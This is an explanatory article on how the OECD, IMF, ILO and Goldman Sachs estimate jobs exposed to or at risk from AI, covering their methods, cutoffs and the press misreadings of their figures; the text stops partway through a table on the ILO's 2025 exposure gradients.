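# OECD estimates of jobs at risk from AI under Stefano Scarpetta, compared with those of the IMF, the ILO and Goldman Sachs

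## What job-exposure estimates measure, and Scarpetta's part in the OECD's

Job-exposure estimates compare what people do at work with what machines can do, to gauge how many jobs artificial intelligence (AI) could affect. Four have circulated widely since 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, put 27 percent of employment in the occupations at highest risk of automation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) classed about 40 percent of jobs worldwide as exposed to AI. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found that a small share of jobs could be automated and that AI could assist workers in a larger share. The investment bank Goldman Sachs put the number exposed at the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

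The four headline figures measure different things, so ranking them from hopeful to gloomy makes little sense. The OECD's 27 percent covers all kinds of machines, including robots, in its member countries. The IMF's 40 percent covers only AI, but it includes poor countries as well as rich ones, and jobs that AI may improve. None of the four is a count of jobs that will disappear.

### Exposure, automation risk and displacement

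Exposure is the overlap between what a job requires and what AI can do, whether AI would replace the worker or help them. Automation risk is how far machines of any kind could take over the skills or tasks of an occupation. Displacement is the actual loss of work to a machine. The same occupation can rank very differently on exposure and automation risk. In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, the OECD chapter that contains the 27 percent figure, Green (2023) reports that managers and science and engineering professionals are among the workers most exposed to AI, but management is among the occupations least at risk of automation. Construction shows the reverse pattern, ranking near the top for automation risk although AI has made little progress in abilities that depend on strength.

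Neither measure shows whether employment in an occupation will fall. Green's example is a warehouse where pickers walk to the shelves to collect the items for each order. If the firm installs an AI system that brings the shelves to the pickers, each order takes less of their time (the displacement effect). The savings may also let the firm cut its prices and win more orders, which raises its demand for labour (the productivity effect), and someone has to monitor and maintain the moving shelves (the new-task, or reinstatement, effect). Suppose the system halves the picking time per order. The warehouse then needs fewer pickers if orders rise by half and more if orders triple, even though the pickers are equally exposed in both cases.

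*Artificial intelligence and employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2021) cites 19th-century weavers as an example of automation increasing employment in an occupation. Machines came to do 98 percent of the tasks needed to weave cloth, but cloth became cheaper and people bought so much more of it that the number of weavers grew. Employment can grow this way only where machines automate part of the job and customers respond strongly to lower prices, a response that exposure scores do not measure.

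### From job descriptions to a share of jobs

Most of these estimates follow the same procedure. Researchers start with a description of each occupation, broken down into skills, abilities or tasks. They score each item for how well AI, or machines in general, can handle it, and combine the scores into one for the occupation. They then choose a cutoff and count the people who work in occupations that score above it.

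Many researchers take their job descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database created in 1998 that covers almost 1,000 occupations. Workers and occupational experts fill in surveys about how important each skill or ability is to a job and what level of it the job demands. For manual dexterity, for example, a low level corresponds to screwing in a light bulb, a medium level to packing oranges into crates quickly, and a high level to performing open-heart surgery.

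To count workers outside the United States, researchers usually use ISCO-08, the ILO's international classification of occupations. Its codes run from one digit for broad groups to four digits for specific occupations. General office clerks and building construction labourers each have a four-digit code, but at two digits the construction labourers are grouped with labourers in mines, factories and transport. Many international surveys publish occupations only at two digits, so a single score covers people who do quite different work.

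Applying American job descriptions to other countries is another problem, because a clerk in Bratislava may do different tasks from a clerk in Ohio. Green defends the practice by citing a 2012 study by Michael Handel, which compared O*NET scores with similar measures from European, Canadian, British and international surveys and found an average correlation of 0.80. Georgieff and Hyee instead let an occupation's exposure differ between countries, using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the OECD asks adults in many countries what they do at work. They found that exposure varied much less between countries than between occupations. The highest exposure for cleaners in any country was only half the lowest exposure for business professionals.

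That is good evidence that a ranking of occupations holds across countries. A count of workers above a cutoff is less reliable when applied to another country, because a modest shift in scores can move a large occupation across the cutoff. The evidence is also weaker for poor countries, which the IMF and the ILO include but PIAAC mostly does not.

### The AI Occupational Exposure index

Both the OECD and the IMF measure exposure with the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) index, created by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. The index draws on a record of technical progress kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. In the version that Georgieff and Hyee describe, the three economists gave a progress score to each of the nine AI applications that had advanced between 2010 and 2015, including image recognition, translation, language modelling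 and strategy games.

They then needed a link between these applications and human abilities. For this they turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked 200 gig workers per application whether it could be used for a given O*NET ability, such as near vision or oral comprehension. The share who answered yes became the strength of the link. The exposure of an ability is the sum, over the nine applications, of link strength times progress:

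exposure of ability j = Σᵢ (sᵢⱼ × pᵢ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the share of respondents who connected application i with ability j, and pᵢ is the progress score of application i. If 60 percent of respondents connected image recognition with near vision, and image recognition had a progress score of 0.5, that pair would add 0.3 to the exposure of near vision. An occupation's score then depends on how much the work relies on each ability.

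On this measure, AI had advanced furthest in information ordering, memorisation and perceptual speed, which is why professionals and managers rank highest and cleaners, farm labourers and food preparation assistants rank lowest. A weak point is that the links rest on the judgements of gig workers whose backgrounds are unknown and who, as Georgieff and Hyee note, may have had no expertise in AI. The index is also backward-looking. Green accepts this, arguing that firms need years to adopt a technology before any effect on employment could show, and adds that early updates for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, ranked occupations in much the same way.

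The OECD and the IMF use different versions of the index. Georgieff and Hyee adapted the version of 2018 and 2019 to 23 OECD countries. Green's charts of exposure reproduce their results, although he cites the 2021 article by Felten, Raj and Seamans in his text. The IMF starts from the 2021 version. The OECD's 27 percent comes from a separate survey, in which AI experts rated how far machines could replicate particular skills and abilities, and not from the index.

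### The dispute over 47, 9 and 14 percent

Well before 2023, an argument over one US figure had made clear how much the choice of method can matter. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation within "perhaps a decade or two". Working with machine-learning researchers at Oxford, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about, read the O*NET description of each, and labelled it 1 if a computer could do all of its tasks and 0 if not.

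To extend these labels to 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables to represent "engineering bottlenecks", their term for things machines still did badly. Three concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity, and four concern social intelligence, such as negotiation and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for every occupation from these variables. They counted occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk. Another 19 percent of employment fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so a cutoff of 0.3 would have raised the headline figure from 47 to 66 percent.

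Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the rest. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This showed that the researchers' judgements followed a consistent pattern in the O*NET variables, but not whether those judgements were right. Frey and Osborne also stated the limits of their figure: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

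Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 percent probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of these clerks could do their work without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne put at 92 percent, the share was 4 percent.

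Arntz and colleagues therefore scored individual jobs, using what workers had reported in PIAAC. The American data identified occupations only by two-digit codes, so several of Frey and Osborne's scores could apply to each worker. They assigned each worker all the possible scores, estimated how the scores varied with workers' tasks and with characteristics such as education and firm size, gave more weight to the scores that best fitted the estimate, and repeated the process until the weights settled. They then applied the resulting relationship to workers in the other countries. With the cutoff still at 70 percent, they estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

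Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so the fall from 47 to 9 percent does not show that machines were less capable than Frey and Osborne believed. The fall came from a change in how the probabilities were spread. In the original, most jobs had either a very high or a very low probability of automation. Once workers' own tasks entered the calculation, most jobs moved towards the middle, and a great many fell below 70 percent. Some of this reflects real variety within occupations, and some is probably statistical, since the predictions of a regression generally vary less than the data behind them.

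Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, kept the focus on individual jobs but went back to the experts' original assessment. They wanted more occupational detail than two-digit codes gave, and the Canadian PIAAC sample had four-digit codes. Quintini (2019), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, explained to a conference in Brussels that these codes let them identify the occupations Frey and Osborne had used. They also looked for survey questions that matched the original bottlenecks to automation, and then predicted the risk for jobs in other countries. Across 32 countries, 14 percent of jobs had an estimated risk of automation above 70 percent.

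| Estimate | What receives a score | Source of task information | Coverage | Share above 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | O*NET | United States | 47 percent |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual jobs, from two-digit occupations | Workers' answers in PIAAC | 21 OECD countries | 9 percent |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual jobs, from four-digit occupations in Canada | Workers' answers in PIAAC | 32 OECD countries | 14 percent |

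*The future of work*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 *Employment Outlook*, presented the organisation's estimate of 14 percent as reassuring compared with Frey and Osborne's "close to 50%". The OECD's estimate, from 2018, counts only jobs with a probability of automation above 70 percent. According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), a further 32 percent of jobs had a probability between 50 and 70 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 50 percent raises the estimate to 46 percent, which makes the contrast less stark.

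The OECD later checked the 14 percent estimate against actual employment in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which divided occupations into a riskier and a safer half. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half and by 18 percent in the safer half. The risk scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow more slowly, though most of the riskier occupations still gained jobs in these years of recovery from the financial crisis. Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport had the fifth-highest risk of 38 occupations, and general and keyboard clerks were just above the average. Employment in both groups grew at close to the average rate of 12 percent. Food preparation assistants had the highest automation risk, very low exposure to AI, and the second-fastest growth in employment.

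### Who made the OECD's estimates

Stefano Scarpetta, an Italian economist, joined the OECD in 1991 and became a senior economist in its Economics Department in 1995. He worked at the World Bank from 2002 to 2006 as labour market adviser and lead economist, then returned to the OECD. From 2013 he led the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs, which produced all the OECD estimates discussed here. He became Chief Economist on 1 April 2026 and now runs the Economics Department.

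Other people produced the estimates. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn were at the Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim. The director of the employment directorate commissioned their paper, and Scarpetta authorised its publication while he held that post. Glenda Quintini was a senior economist on his staff. Her co-author, Ljubica Nedelkoska, came from outside, and Harvard's Growth Lab lists their study among its fellows' working papers. Alexandre Georgieff, Raphaela Hyee and Andrew Green worked in the directorate. Quintini and Julie Lassébie produced the expert survey behind the 27 percent figure.

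Scarpetta led the directorate, approved its papers and presented its results. The OECD's working papers carry a notice that they do not represent the official views of the organisation or its members, and the 9 percent figure is still attributed to the ZEW economists. By 2021, however, the directorate was describing the 14 percent figure as what "the OECD has estimated", in a brief that carried the same notice and listed Scarpetta as the first contact.

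## The OECD's 27 percent and its later measures

In 2021 Julie Lassébie and Glenda Quintini, of the OECD's employment directorate, asked experts from several fields of AI research to rate how far machines could replicate each of 98 skills and abilities that people use at work. The two economists published the results in 2022 as *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. A year later Green drew the 27 percent figure from their data for his chapter of the *OECD Employment Outlook 2023*, the organisation's annual report on labour markets.

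Frey and Osborne had judged whole occupations. Rating skills instead lets researchers see which parts of a job machines could take over and which remain "bottlenecks". According to Green, the experts considered every kind of automation technology, including robots, because firms tend to use several technologies together, which makes their effects on jobs hard to separate, and because AI is also improving older machines. Industrial robots used to move only objects of a fixed size along a fixed path, whereas robots with AI can pick up objects of various shapes lying at unpredictable angles.

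### From expert ratings to a share of employment

An occupation's risk of automation is the average rating of the skills and abilities it uses, weighted by how important O*NET says each one is to the work:

risk of occupation o = Σₖ (wₒₖ × rₖ) / Σₖ wₒₖ

Here rₖ is the experts' average rating of skill k, and wₒₖ is the importance of that skill in occupation o. The result ranges from 0 to 5. The following example uses invented numbers and only three skills.

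| Skill | Experts' rating | Importance for a manager | Importance for a labourer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Strength | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Negotiation | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The manager scores (4×4 + 1×3 + 5×1) / 10 = 2.4, and the labourer scores (2×4 + 5×3 + 1×1) / 8 = 3.0. The manager relies more on memorisation, which machines do best, but has the lower risk because the job also relies heavily on negotiation, which they do badly.

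The "highest risk" group is the quarter of occupations with the highest scores. In 2019 these occupations accounted for 27 percent of employment on average across the OECD countries in the sample. Lassébie and Quintini's figure was 28 percent, and Green attributes the difference to their wider set of countries, which included some outside the OECD.

The top quartile will contain a quarter of occupations however capable machines are. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the top quartile would account for exactly 25 percent of employment, so a result of 27 percent means only that the riskiest occupations are slightly larger than average. If the experts had raised every rating by half a point, every occupation's score would have risen by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same, and the headline figure would still have been 27 percent. The share changes only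 if occupations change places in the ranking or people move between occupations.

For this reason, the increase in the OECD's estimate from 14 percent in 2018 to 27 percent in 2023 is not evidence that the risk doubled. The earlier estimate counted jobs with a probability of automation above 70 percent, a fixed cutoff that more jobs would cross as machines improved.

Comparisons between countries are more informative, because the list of high-risk occupations is the same everywhere and only the share of people working in them varies. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OECD Warns "27% of Jobs at Risk of Disappearing Due to AI"* (2023), the share of jobs in these occupations was 36.4 percent in Hungary, 35.7 percent in Slovakia and 35.2 percent in the Czech Republic, against an average of 26.8 percent. Green reports the lowest shares in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden, and links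 high shares to manufacturing and routine work. The method gives a Hungarian machine operator and a Swedish one the same score, so these gaps come from each country's mix of occupations, not from how its firms organise the work.

Lassébie and Quintini found that even in the highest-risk occupations, only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable. (The match with the OECD's 27 percent figure is a coincidence.) They concluded that these jobs would not disappear completely, but that firms would reorganise the work and workers would have to retrain. An occupation's average score does not show how many of its skills are highly automatable. Two skills rated 5 and 1 have the same average as two rated 3, but a machine could take over the skill rated 5 almost entirely, while it might only help with those rated 3.

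### Why managers are exposed and labourers at risk

Green compares the survey's ranking of occupations by automation risk with Georgieff and Hyee's ranking by exposure to AI, and the two are nearly opposite. Chief executives, like other managers and professionals, are among the most exposed to AI, but in the expert survey management was among the occupations least at risk of automation, along with community and social service. Construction and extraction (mining and drilling) were among those most at risk, as were farming, fishing and forestry. Production and transportation ranked some way below them.

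Green's main explanation is the bottlenecks, the skills that machines still lack. Machines can now do several of the things that highly skilled people do, but these people's jobs also require many bottleneck skills, which lower the average. For chief executives he adds a legal and ethical barrier, because firms will probably always need a human in charge, however many of the tasks AI could do.

The rankings also differ in the technologies they cover and in their dates. Georgieff and Hyee's scores reflect progress in AI alone between 2010 and 2015, whereas the survey collected opinions in 2021 about machines of all kinds. Because the experts did not rate AI separately from robotics, the survey cannot show how much of the risk in construction comes from AI. Green suggests that a bricklayer's work can look like a very large number of routine tasks in an order that keeps changing, and that AI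 may be able to automate many of them.

Both sets of data predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. This matters more for the professionals than for the labourers, because the new systems write, summarise and program. If experts now gave higher ratings to skills that managers and lawyers use heavily, those occupations would move up the ranking, and the 27 percent would cover different people even if the number hardly changed.

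### Scarpetta's presentation and the press reports

Scarpetta and Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, launched the *Outlook* on 11 July 2023. The first half of their slides (Cormann and Scarpetta, 2023) covered wages, vacancies and inflation. They began the half on AI by saying that there was little evidence of significant effects on employment so far, then discussed improvements in job quality. After that they showed the chart of high-risk employment by country, under the title "But there are risks to employment". The caption correctly referred to automation, but the chart was in a part of the talk headed "The impact of AI on jobs and workers", and the slide did not mention robots.

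Scarpetta struck a similar balance in the report's editorial, *Beyond the hype on AI* (OECD, 2023). *OECD says wealthiest economies on brink of AI revolution* (O'Callaghan, 2023) quotes him as writing that AI was used mostly by large companies that were still experimenting with it, and that many firms seemed reluctant to replace staff. "However, it is also clear that the potential for substitution remains significant", he continued, raising fears of lower wages and job losses. He also listed ethical problems, including privacy, bias and accountability for automated decisions. In the news conference remarks quoted in RTÉ's *27% of jobs at high risk from AI revolution* (2023), he discussed inflation and argued that firms had some room in their profits to raise wages.

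Newspapers mostly led with the 27 percent, and many defined it wrongly. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, told readers that the jobs at highest risk were those using "more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities" that experts consider easy to automate. BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023) has the same sentence, and PYMNTS's *OECD: 27% of Jobs like Administrative Work Could Be Easily Automated* (2023) credits its version to a same-day Reuters story. Green's chapter contains no such rule. The wording may be a garbled version of "top quartile", or of the finding that 18 to 27 percent of skills in these occupations were highly automatable.

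The press definition, "more than 25" highly automatable skills and abilities, would produce a much smaller group. If an occupation required all 98 skills and abilities and 18 to 27 percent of them were highly automatable, it would have between 18 and 26 that were. Only occupations at the very top of that range could meet the press definition. The press version also replaces a relative cutoff with a fixed one, so readers would expect the share to grow as AI improves.

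Other reports attached the number to the wrong workers. The Irish Times' *OECD says rich economies on cusp of AI revolution* (2023) described the 27 percent as highly skilled, white-collar jobs in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Green names these three fields at the start of his chapter, but only when describing a fear that he then tests against the evidence. The technology news site The Decoder gave the 27 percent and then listed managers, chief executives and engineers as particularly at risk, but those occupations come from the exposure ranking. The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, extended the figure to one in four jobs "worldwide" at risk of disappearing.

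The OECD's own wording probably added to the confusion. Its press release introduced the figure with the words "taking the effect of AI into account", which a hurried reader could take to mean that AI was the cause. The OECD added in the next sentence that highly skilled occupations faced the least risk. Its web page for the *Outlook* was clearer, giving 27 percent as the share "when considering all automation technologies including AI".

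### The regional estimate of 2024

In November 2024 the OECD published an estimate for generative AI alone in *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024*, a report by its Local Employment and Economic Development programme. The programme is part of the Centre for Entrepreneurship, SMEs, Regions and Cities, not the directorate that Scarpetta led. The OECD's Korean summary of the report (2025) credits the Centre.

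The OECD chapter *Beyond automation* (2024) counts a worker as exposed if generative AI could help them do at least 20 percent of their tasks in half the time, and as highly exposed if it could do so for at least 50 percent. Researchers affiliated with OpenAI had used a similar halved-time test in 2023. In a 40-hour week in which every task lasts equally long, a worker exactly at the 20 percent cutoff would save four hours, and one at the 50 percent cutoff would save ten. Employers might use that time to get more done or to employ fewer people, and the measure does not distinguish between the two.

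About a quarter of workers in OECD countries passed the 20 percent cutoff with the generative AI then available. The share ranged from 13 percent in the least exposed region to 48 percent in the most exposed. The OECD also estimated that once generative AI was built into other software, more than 70 percent of workers could be exposed and almost 40 percent could be highly exposed. In some regions, the exposed share could pass 90 percent. The share can rise this way because the cutoff is fixed, so workers can pass it without changing jobs as the tools improve. That could not happen with the 2023 measure, which used the top quartile.

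The people counted in "about a quarter" are largely different from those in the 27 percent, although the two figures are similar. On average 32 percent of workers in urban areas were exposed, compared with 21 percent elsewhere, and exposure was higher among women and highly skilled workers. Earlier automation had mainly affected men, low-skilled workers and manufacturing regions. The OECD (2024) said in its press release that regions once thought to be at fairly low risk of automation were now among the most exposed.

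The OECD names both Greater London and Prague among the regions it expects to be significantly more exposed to generative AI, although the United Kingdom has one of the lowest shares of employment in occupations at high risk of automation and the Czech Republic has one of the highest. Much of the regional variation comes from industry, because places with many jobs in education, healthcare, finance, and information and communication technology are the most exposed.

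### The AI Capability Gap index of 2026

The OECD's newest measure comes from its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project, part of the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI). The project studies what schools should teach if machines can do more and more of what people learn there. In May 2026 it released *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper meant to help governments think about the next five to ten years. Scarpetta had by then moved to the Economics Department.

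The measure starts from nine scales of what AI can do. Six cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including about one's own reasoning), and learning and memory. The other three cover vision, the manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, rising towards full human equivalence, and a system reaches a level only if it performs accurately and consistently at that level. More than 50 outside experts worked on the scales over five years. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) presented a trial version of the scales and placed the AI of the time between levels 2 and 3.

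For the 2026 paper the researchers mapped the scales to the requirements of roughly 900 occupations and compared these with current AI. The AI Capability Gap index expresses the distance that remains, so a low number means high exposure. Two news reports describe the results. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* (2026), the lowest and highest groups were these:

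| Occupation group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Chief executives, psychiatrists, judges and firefighters are among the individual occupations furthest from what AI can do, although Georgieff and Hyee ranked chief executives among the most exposed. Food preparation was at the bottom of their ranking but now has the third-smallest gap. The likely reason for these differences is that the older index measures whether a job draws on abilities in which AI has progressed, while the gap index takes into account how high a level the job demands. A chief executive's work relies heavily on language and reasoning, but at a level that AI had not reached. A kitchen assistant needs little of either, and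 a job with modest demands can have a small gap even if AI is not especially good at it.

The index has no cutoff, so it doesn't give a share of jobs at risk. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. AI has advanced quickly since 2025, so the index is only as current as its latest ratings, but the researchers designed it so that they could update it.

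Wealth Professional also said the results showed who faces "the most immediate displacement risk", and that clerical workers face it "now". According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* (2026), the OECD had stressed that the index did not predict automation or job loss. What happens to these workers also depends on costs, regulation and how firms organise the work.

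### Office clerks and construction labourers

The four OECD measures place clerks and labourers as follows. "Probably" marks an inference from the broader pattern.

| Measure | OECD department | Office clerks | Construction labourers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgieff and Hyee's AI exposure ranking | Employment, Labour and Social Affairs | Not among the groups Green names at either end | Probably low, since AI had progressed least in strength |
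| Expert survey behind the 27 percent | Employment, Labour and Social Affairs | Not among the groups Green names at either end | In one of the groups most at risk |
| Generative-AI exposure by region | Entrepreneurship, SMEs, Regions and Cities | Probably high | Probably low |
| AI Capability Gap index | Educational Research and Innovation | Very high exposure: a gap of 0.8 for the group | Lower exposure: a gap probably above 2.6 for the group |

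The newer measures are much more definite about clerks. File clerks, billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers all have a gap at or near zero, which means that current AI already comes close to meeting every job requirement the index counts. In 2023 PYMNTS used administrative work as its example of the 27 percent, but the OECD's text pointed to construction and farming, and the PYMNTS example fits the 2026 index far better.

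The evidence on construction labourers is less direct. Both news reports list office support, production, food preparation and sales, in that order, as the groups with the smallest gaps, so construction should have a larger gap than all four. Digital Watch adds that gaps were larger in occupations with non-standardised physical activity, which fits building sites, where the ground, the weather and the job change daily.

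Construction led the 2021 survey but now appears to trail office work in the 2026 index. Both count robots, so their inclusion cannot explain the change, which may come from what the experts had to judge. In the survey they rated skills and abilities one at a time, and machines have long been able to lift more than people. The 2026 scales for manipulation and robotic intelligence measure how close machines come to full human ability, which for a labourer includes handling awkward materials in a place not set up for robots.

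## How the IMF and the ILO separate jobs AI may replace from jobs it may help

The IMF and the ILO both tried to separate the workers AI might replace from those it might help, which none of the OECD's measures does. The IMF's economists considered whether society would let AI do a job unsupervised, while the ILO's researchers considered how many of the job's tasks AI could do. Both institutions place office clerks among the workers AI is most likely to replace, but their totals differ widely.

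### How the IMF measures complementarity

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a note by IMF staff, is the source of the 40 percent figure. It uses the AIOE index for exposure and, for complementarity, an index that Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) had built a few months earlier in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*.

The second index is based on the idea that equally exposed jobs can have different prospects. Telemarketers and lawyers, for example, have similar exposure scores. AI could take over much of a telemarketer's work, such as describing products and recording customers' details. But few societies would let AI argue a case in court or hand down a ruling on its own, so it is more likely to help lawyers and judges than to replace them.

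O*NET describes 57 "work contexts", the physical and social conditions of a job. Pizzinelli and colleagues picked the 11 they judged most relevant, added the level of preparation a job requires, and grouped the 12 items into six components.

| Component | Items from O*NET |
|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking |
| Responsibility | For the results of others' work; for others' health and safety |
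| Physical conditions | Work outdoors; closeness to other people |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors; freedom to make decisions; how often decisions arise |
| Routine | How automated the work already is (reversed); how unstructured it is |
| Skills | Education, training and experience needed |

Each item has a score of up to 100. The index, θ, is the average of the six components divided by 100. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, and the median occupation scores 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues then reduce an occupation's exposure according to how far its θ lies above the minimum:

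adjusted exposure = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

An occupation with an exposure of 0.8 and the median θ would have an adjusted exposure of 0.8 × (1 − 0.27), or about 0.58. Even for surgeons, the adjustment removes only 47 percent of exposure. After the adjustment, managers and professionals fall well below clerical workers, who have the highest average score of any broad group.

Several of the components are reasons AI might not replace a worker, but they aren't evidence that it would help. Outdoor work, for example, raises θ because a machine able to do it would be expensive. The protection may also weaken if society comes to trust AI with more decisions. When Pizzinelli and colleagues halved the effect of θ in the formula to represent this change, the gap in exposure between rich and emerging economies widened again.

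### The cutoffs behind the 40 percent

The 40 percent figure does not depend on this formula. Cazzaniga and colleagues counted an occupation as highly exposed if its AIOE score was above the median for all occupations, and as highly complementary if its θ was above the median. They ignored complementarity in the less exposed half, where AI has little to do with the main work. They then applied the two cutoffs to employment data from more than 100 countries.

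| Country group | Highly exposed (percent of employment) | Of which high complementarity | Of which low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 40 | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart |
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Emerging markets | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 |

Low-complementarity jobs are the larger part in all three groups of countries, so they must be worldwide too. The groups differ mainly because their people do different kinds of work. Britain has many professionals, managers and clerks, while most Indian workers are farmers, craftspeople or labourers.

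Both cutoffs are relative, like the OECD's top quartile. Half of all occupations count as highly exposed by definition, but they employ only about 40 percent of the world's workers. An advance in AI that raised every occupation's score without changing their order would not change that share.

Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned against this use of the numbers. They wrote that the AIOE index shows which workers are more exposed than others but is not suited to a headline count of exposed workers, and that the same is true of θ. An absolute figure, they wrote, "would not be prudent at this stage". Three months later, all five co-wrote the IMF note with three others, and its summary states that almost 40 percent of global employment "is exposed to AI". The note explains only in its methods section that the cutoffs are relative. As with the OECD's figure, this problem does not affect comparisons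 between countries.

The cutoff for complementarity deserves even more caution. An occupation with a θ of 0.57 is classed as at risk of replacement and one with a θ of 0.59 as one that may benefit, although the formula would reduce their exposure by almost the same amount (26 and 28 percent). Surgeons have also changed category, from the less exposed half in Pizzinelli and colleagues' paper to high exposure and high complementarity in the 2024 note.

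### The ILO's task scores of 2023

In August 2023, ILO researchers Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond published *Generative AI and jobs*, the first global estimate of how many jobs generative AI could affect. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to score the more than 3,000 tasks that ISCO-08 lists across occupations. According to the ILO's 2025 update, *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues), a program sent GPT-4 one task at a time, along with its occupation, and asked for a score and a written justification. A score of 0 meant that generative AI could not do the task, and 1 meant that it could do the task without a person.

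The researchers then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each occupation's task scores. The standard deviation shows how widely the scores vary. The following example uses invented scores for three occupations with four tasks each.

| Occupation | Task scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Swimming teacher | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
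| Site labourer | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The clerk's task scores have a high mean and little variation, so AI could do nearly everything in the job. The ILO called this automation potential. The swimming teacher's scores have a low mean and wide variation, because AI could draw up the timetable and help plan lessons, but somebody has to be at the pool. The ILO called this augmentation potential. The labourer's job has neither kind of potential. The ILO put occupations between the first two types in a category it named "the big unknown".

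On this test, 2.3 percent of global employment had automation potential, 13 percent had augmentation potential, and 16.2 percent was in the "big unknown". *Generative AI and jobs* (2023), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, puts the automation share at 5.5 percent in high-income countries and 0.4 percent in low-income ones, and more than twice as high for women as for men. Most of this pattern comes from clerical work, which employs many women and is more common in rich countries. Based on GPT-4's scores, 24 percent of clerical tasks were highly exposed and another 58 percent were moderately exposed, while only 1 to 4 percent of tasks in the other occupational groups were highly exposed.

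Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond checked whether GPT-4's scores stayed stable over time and read its justifications. They also grouped tasks scoring above 0.8 by meaning and reviewed the groups. These checks could catch erratic or absurd answers, but they could miss scores that were consistently too high, as GPT-4's were for some clerical tasks. It gave scores of up to 0.9 to tasks such as taking meeting notes or scheduling appointments. Two years later, the ILO's researchers judged that these still took substantial human effort.

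### The refined index of May 2025

For the 2025 update the ILO worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute, and added human judgement. The researchers first tried three language models on the 29,753 tasks in Poland's national classification of occupations. Clerical work came out as the most exposed in all three models' results, but the results for other work differed so much that it was hard to know which model to follow.

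The researchers therefore surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland, who rated a sample of 2,861 tasks from their own broad occupational group. Specialists from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry reviewed 608 of these tasks. The OECD had surveyed AI researchers, but the ILO chose people who knew about work because it believed technology experts tend to overestimate what machines can do in real workplaces. The researchers then used two language models to weigh the workers' scores against the specialists' and propose final ones. The score for welding, for instance, fell from the workers' 0.43 to the specialists' 0.05, while the score for estimating a household budget rose from 0.37 to 0.64.

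A model used these examples to rescore the ISCO-08 tasks, and the researchers reviewed by hand the 364 tasks whose scores had changed most since 2023. The average score for an occupation fell only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. Clerical scores fell, while scores for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations rose because AI could now handle images, sound and multi-step computer work.

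The survey had some weaknesses. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and for 91.5 percent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. The specialists' review was meant to correct for this, but it directly covered only about a fifth of the sample. The index also gives every task in an occupation equal weight, because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish classification records which tasks take up most of the day.

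Four "gradients" of exposure replaced the old categories:

| Gradient | Mean task score | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 0.6 or more | Mean minus standard deviation is at least 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.6 | None in practice |
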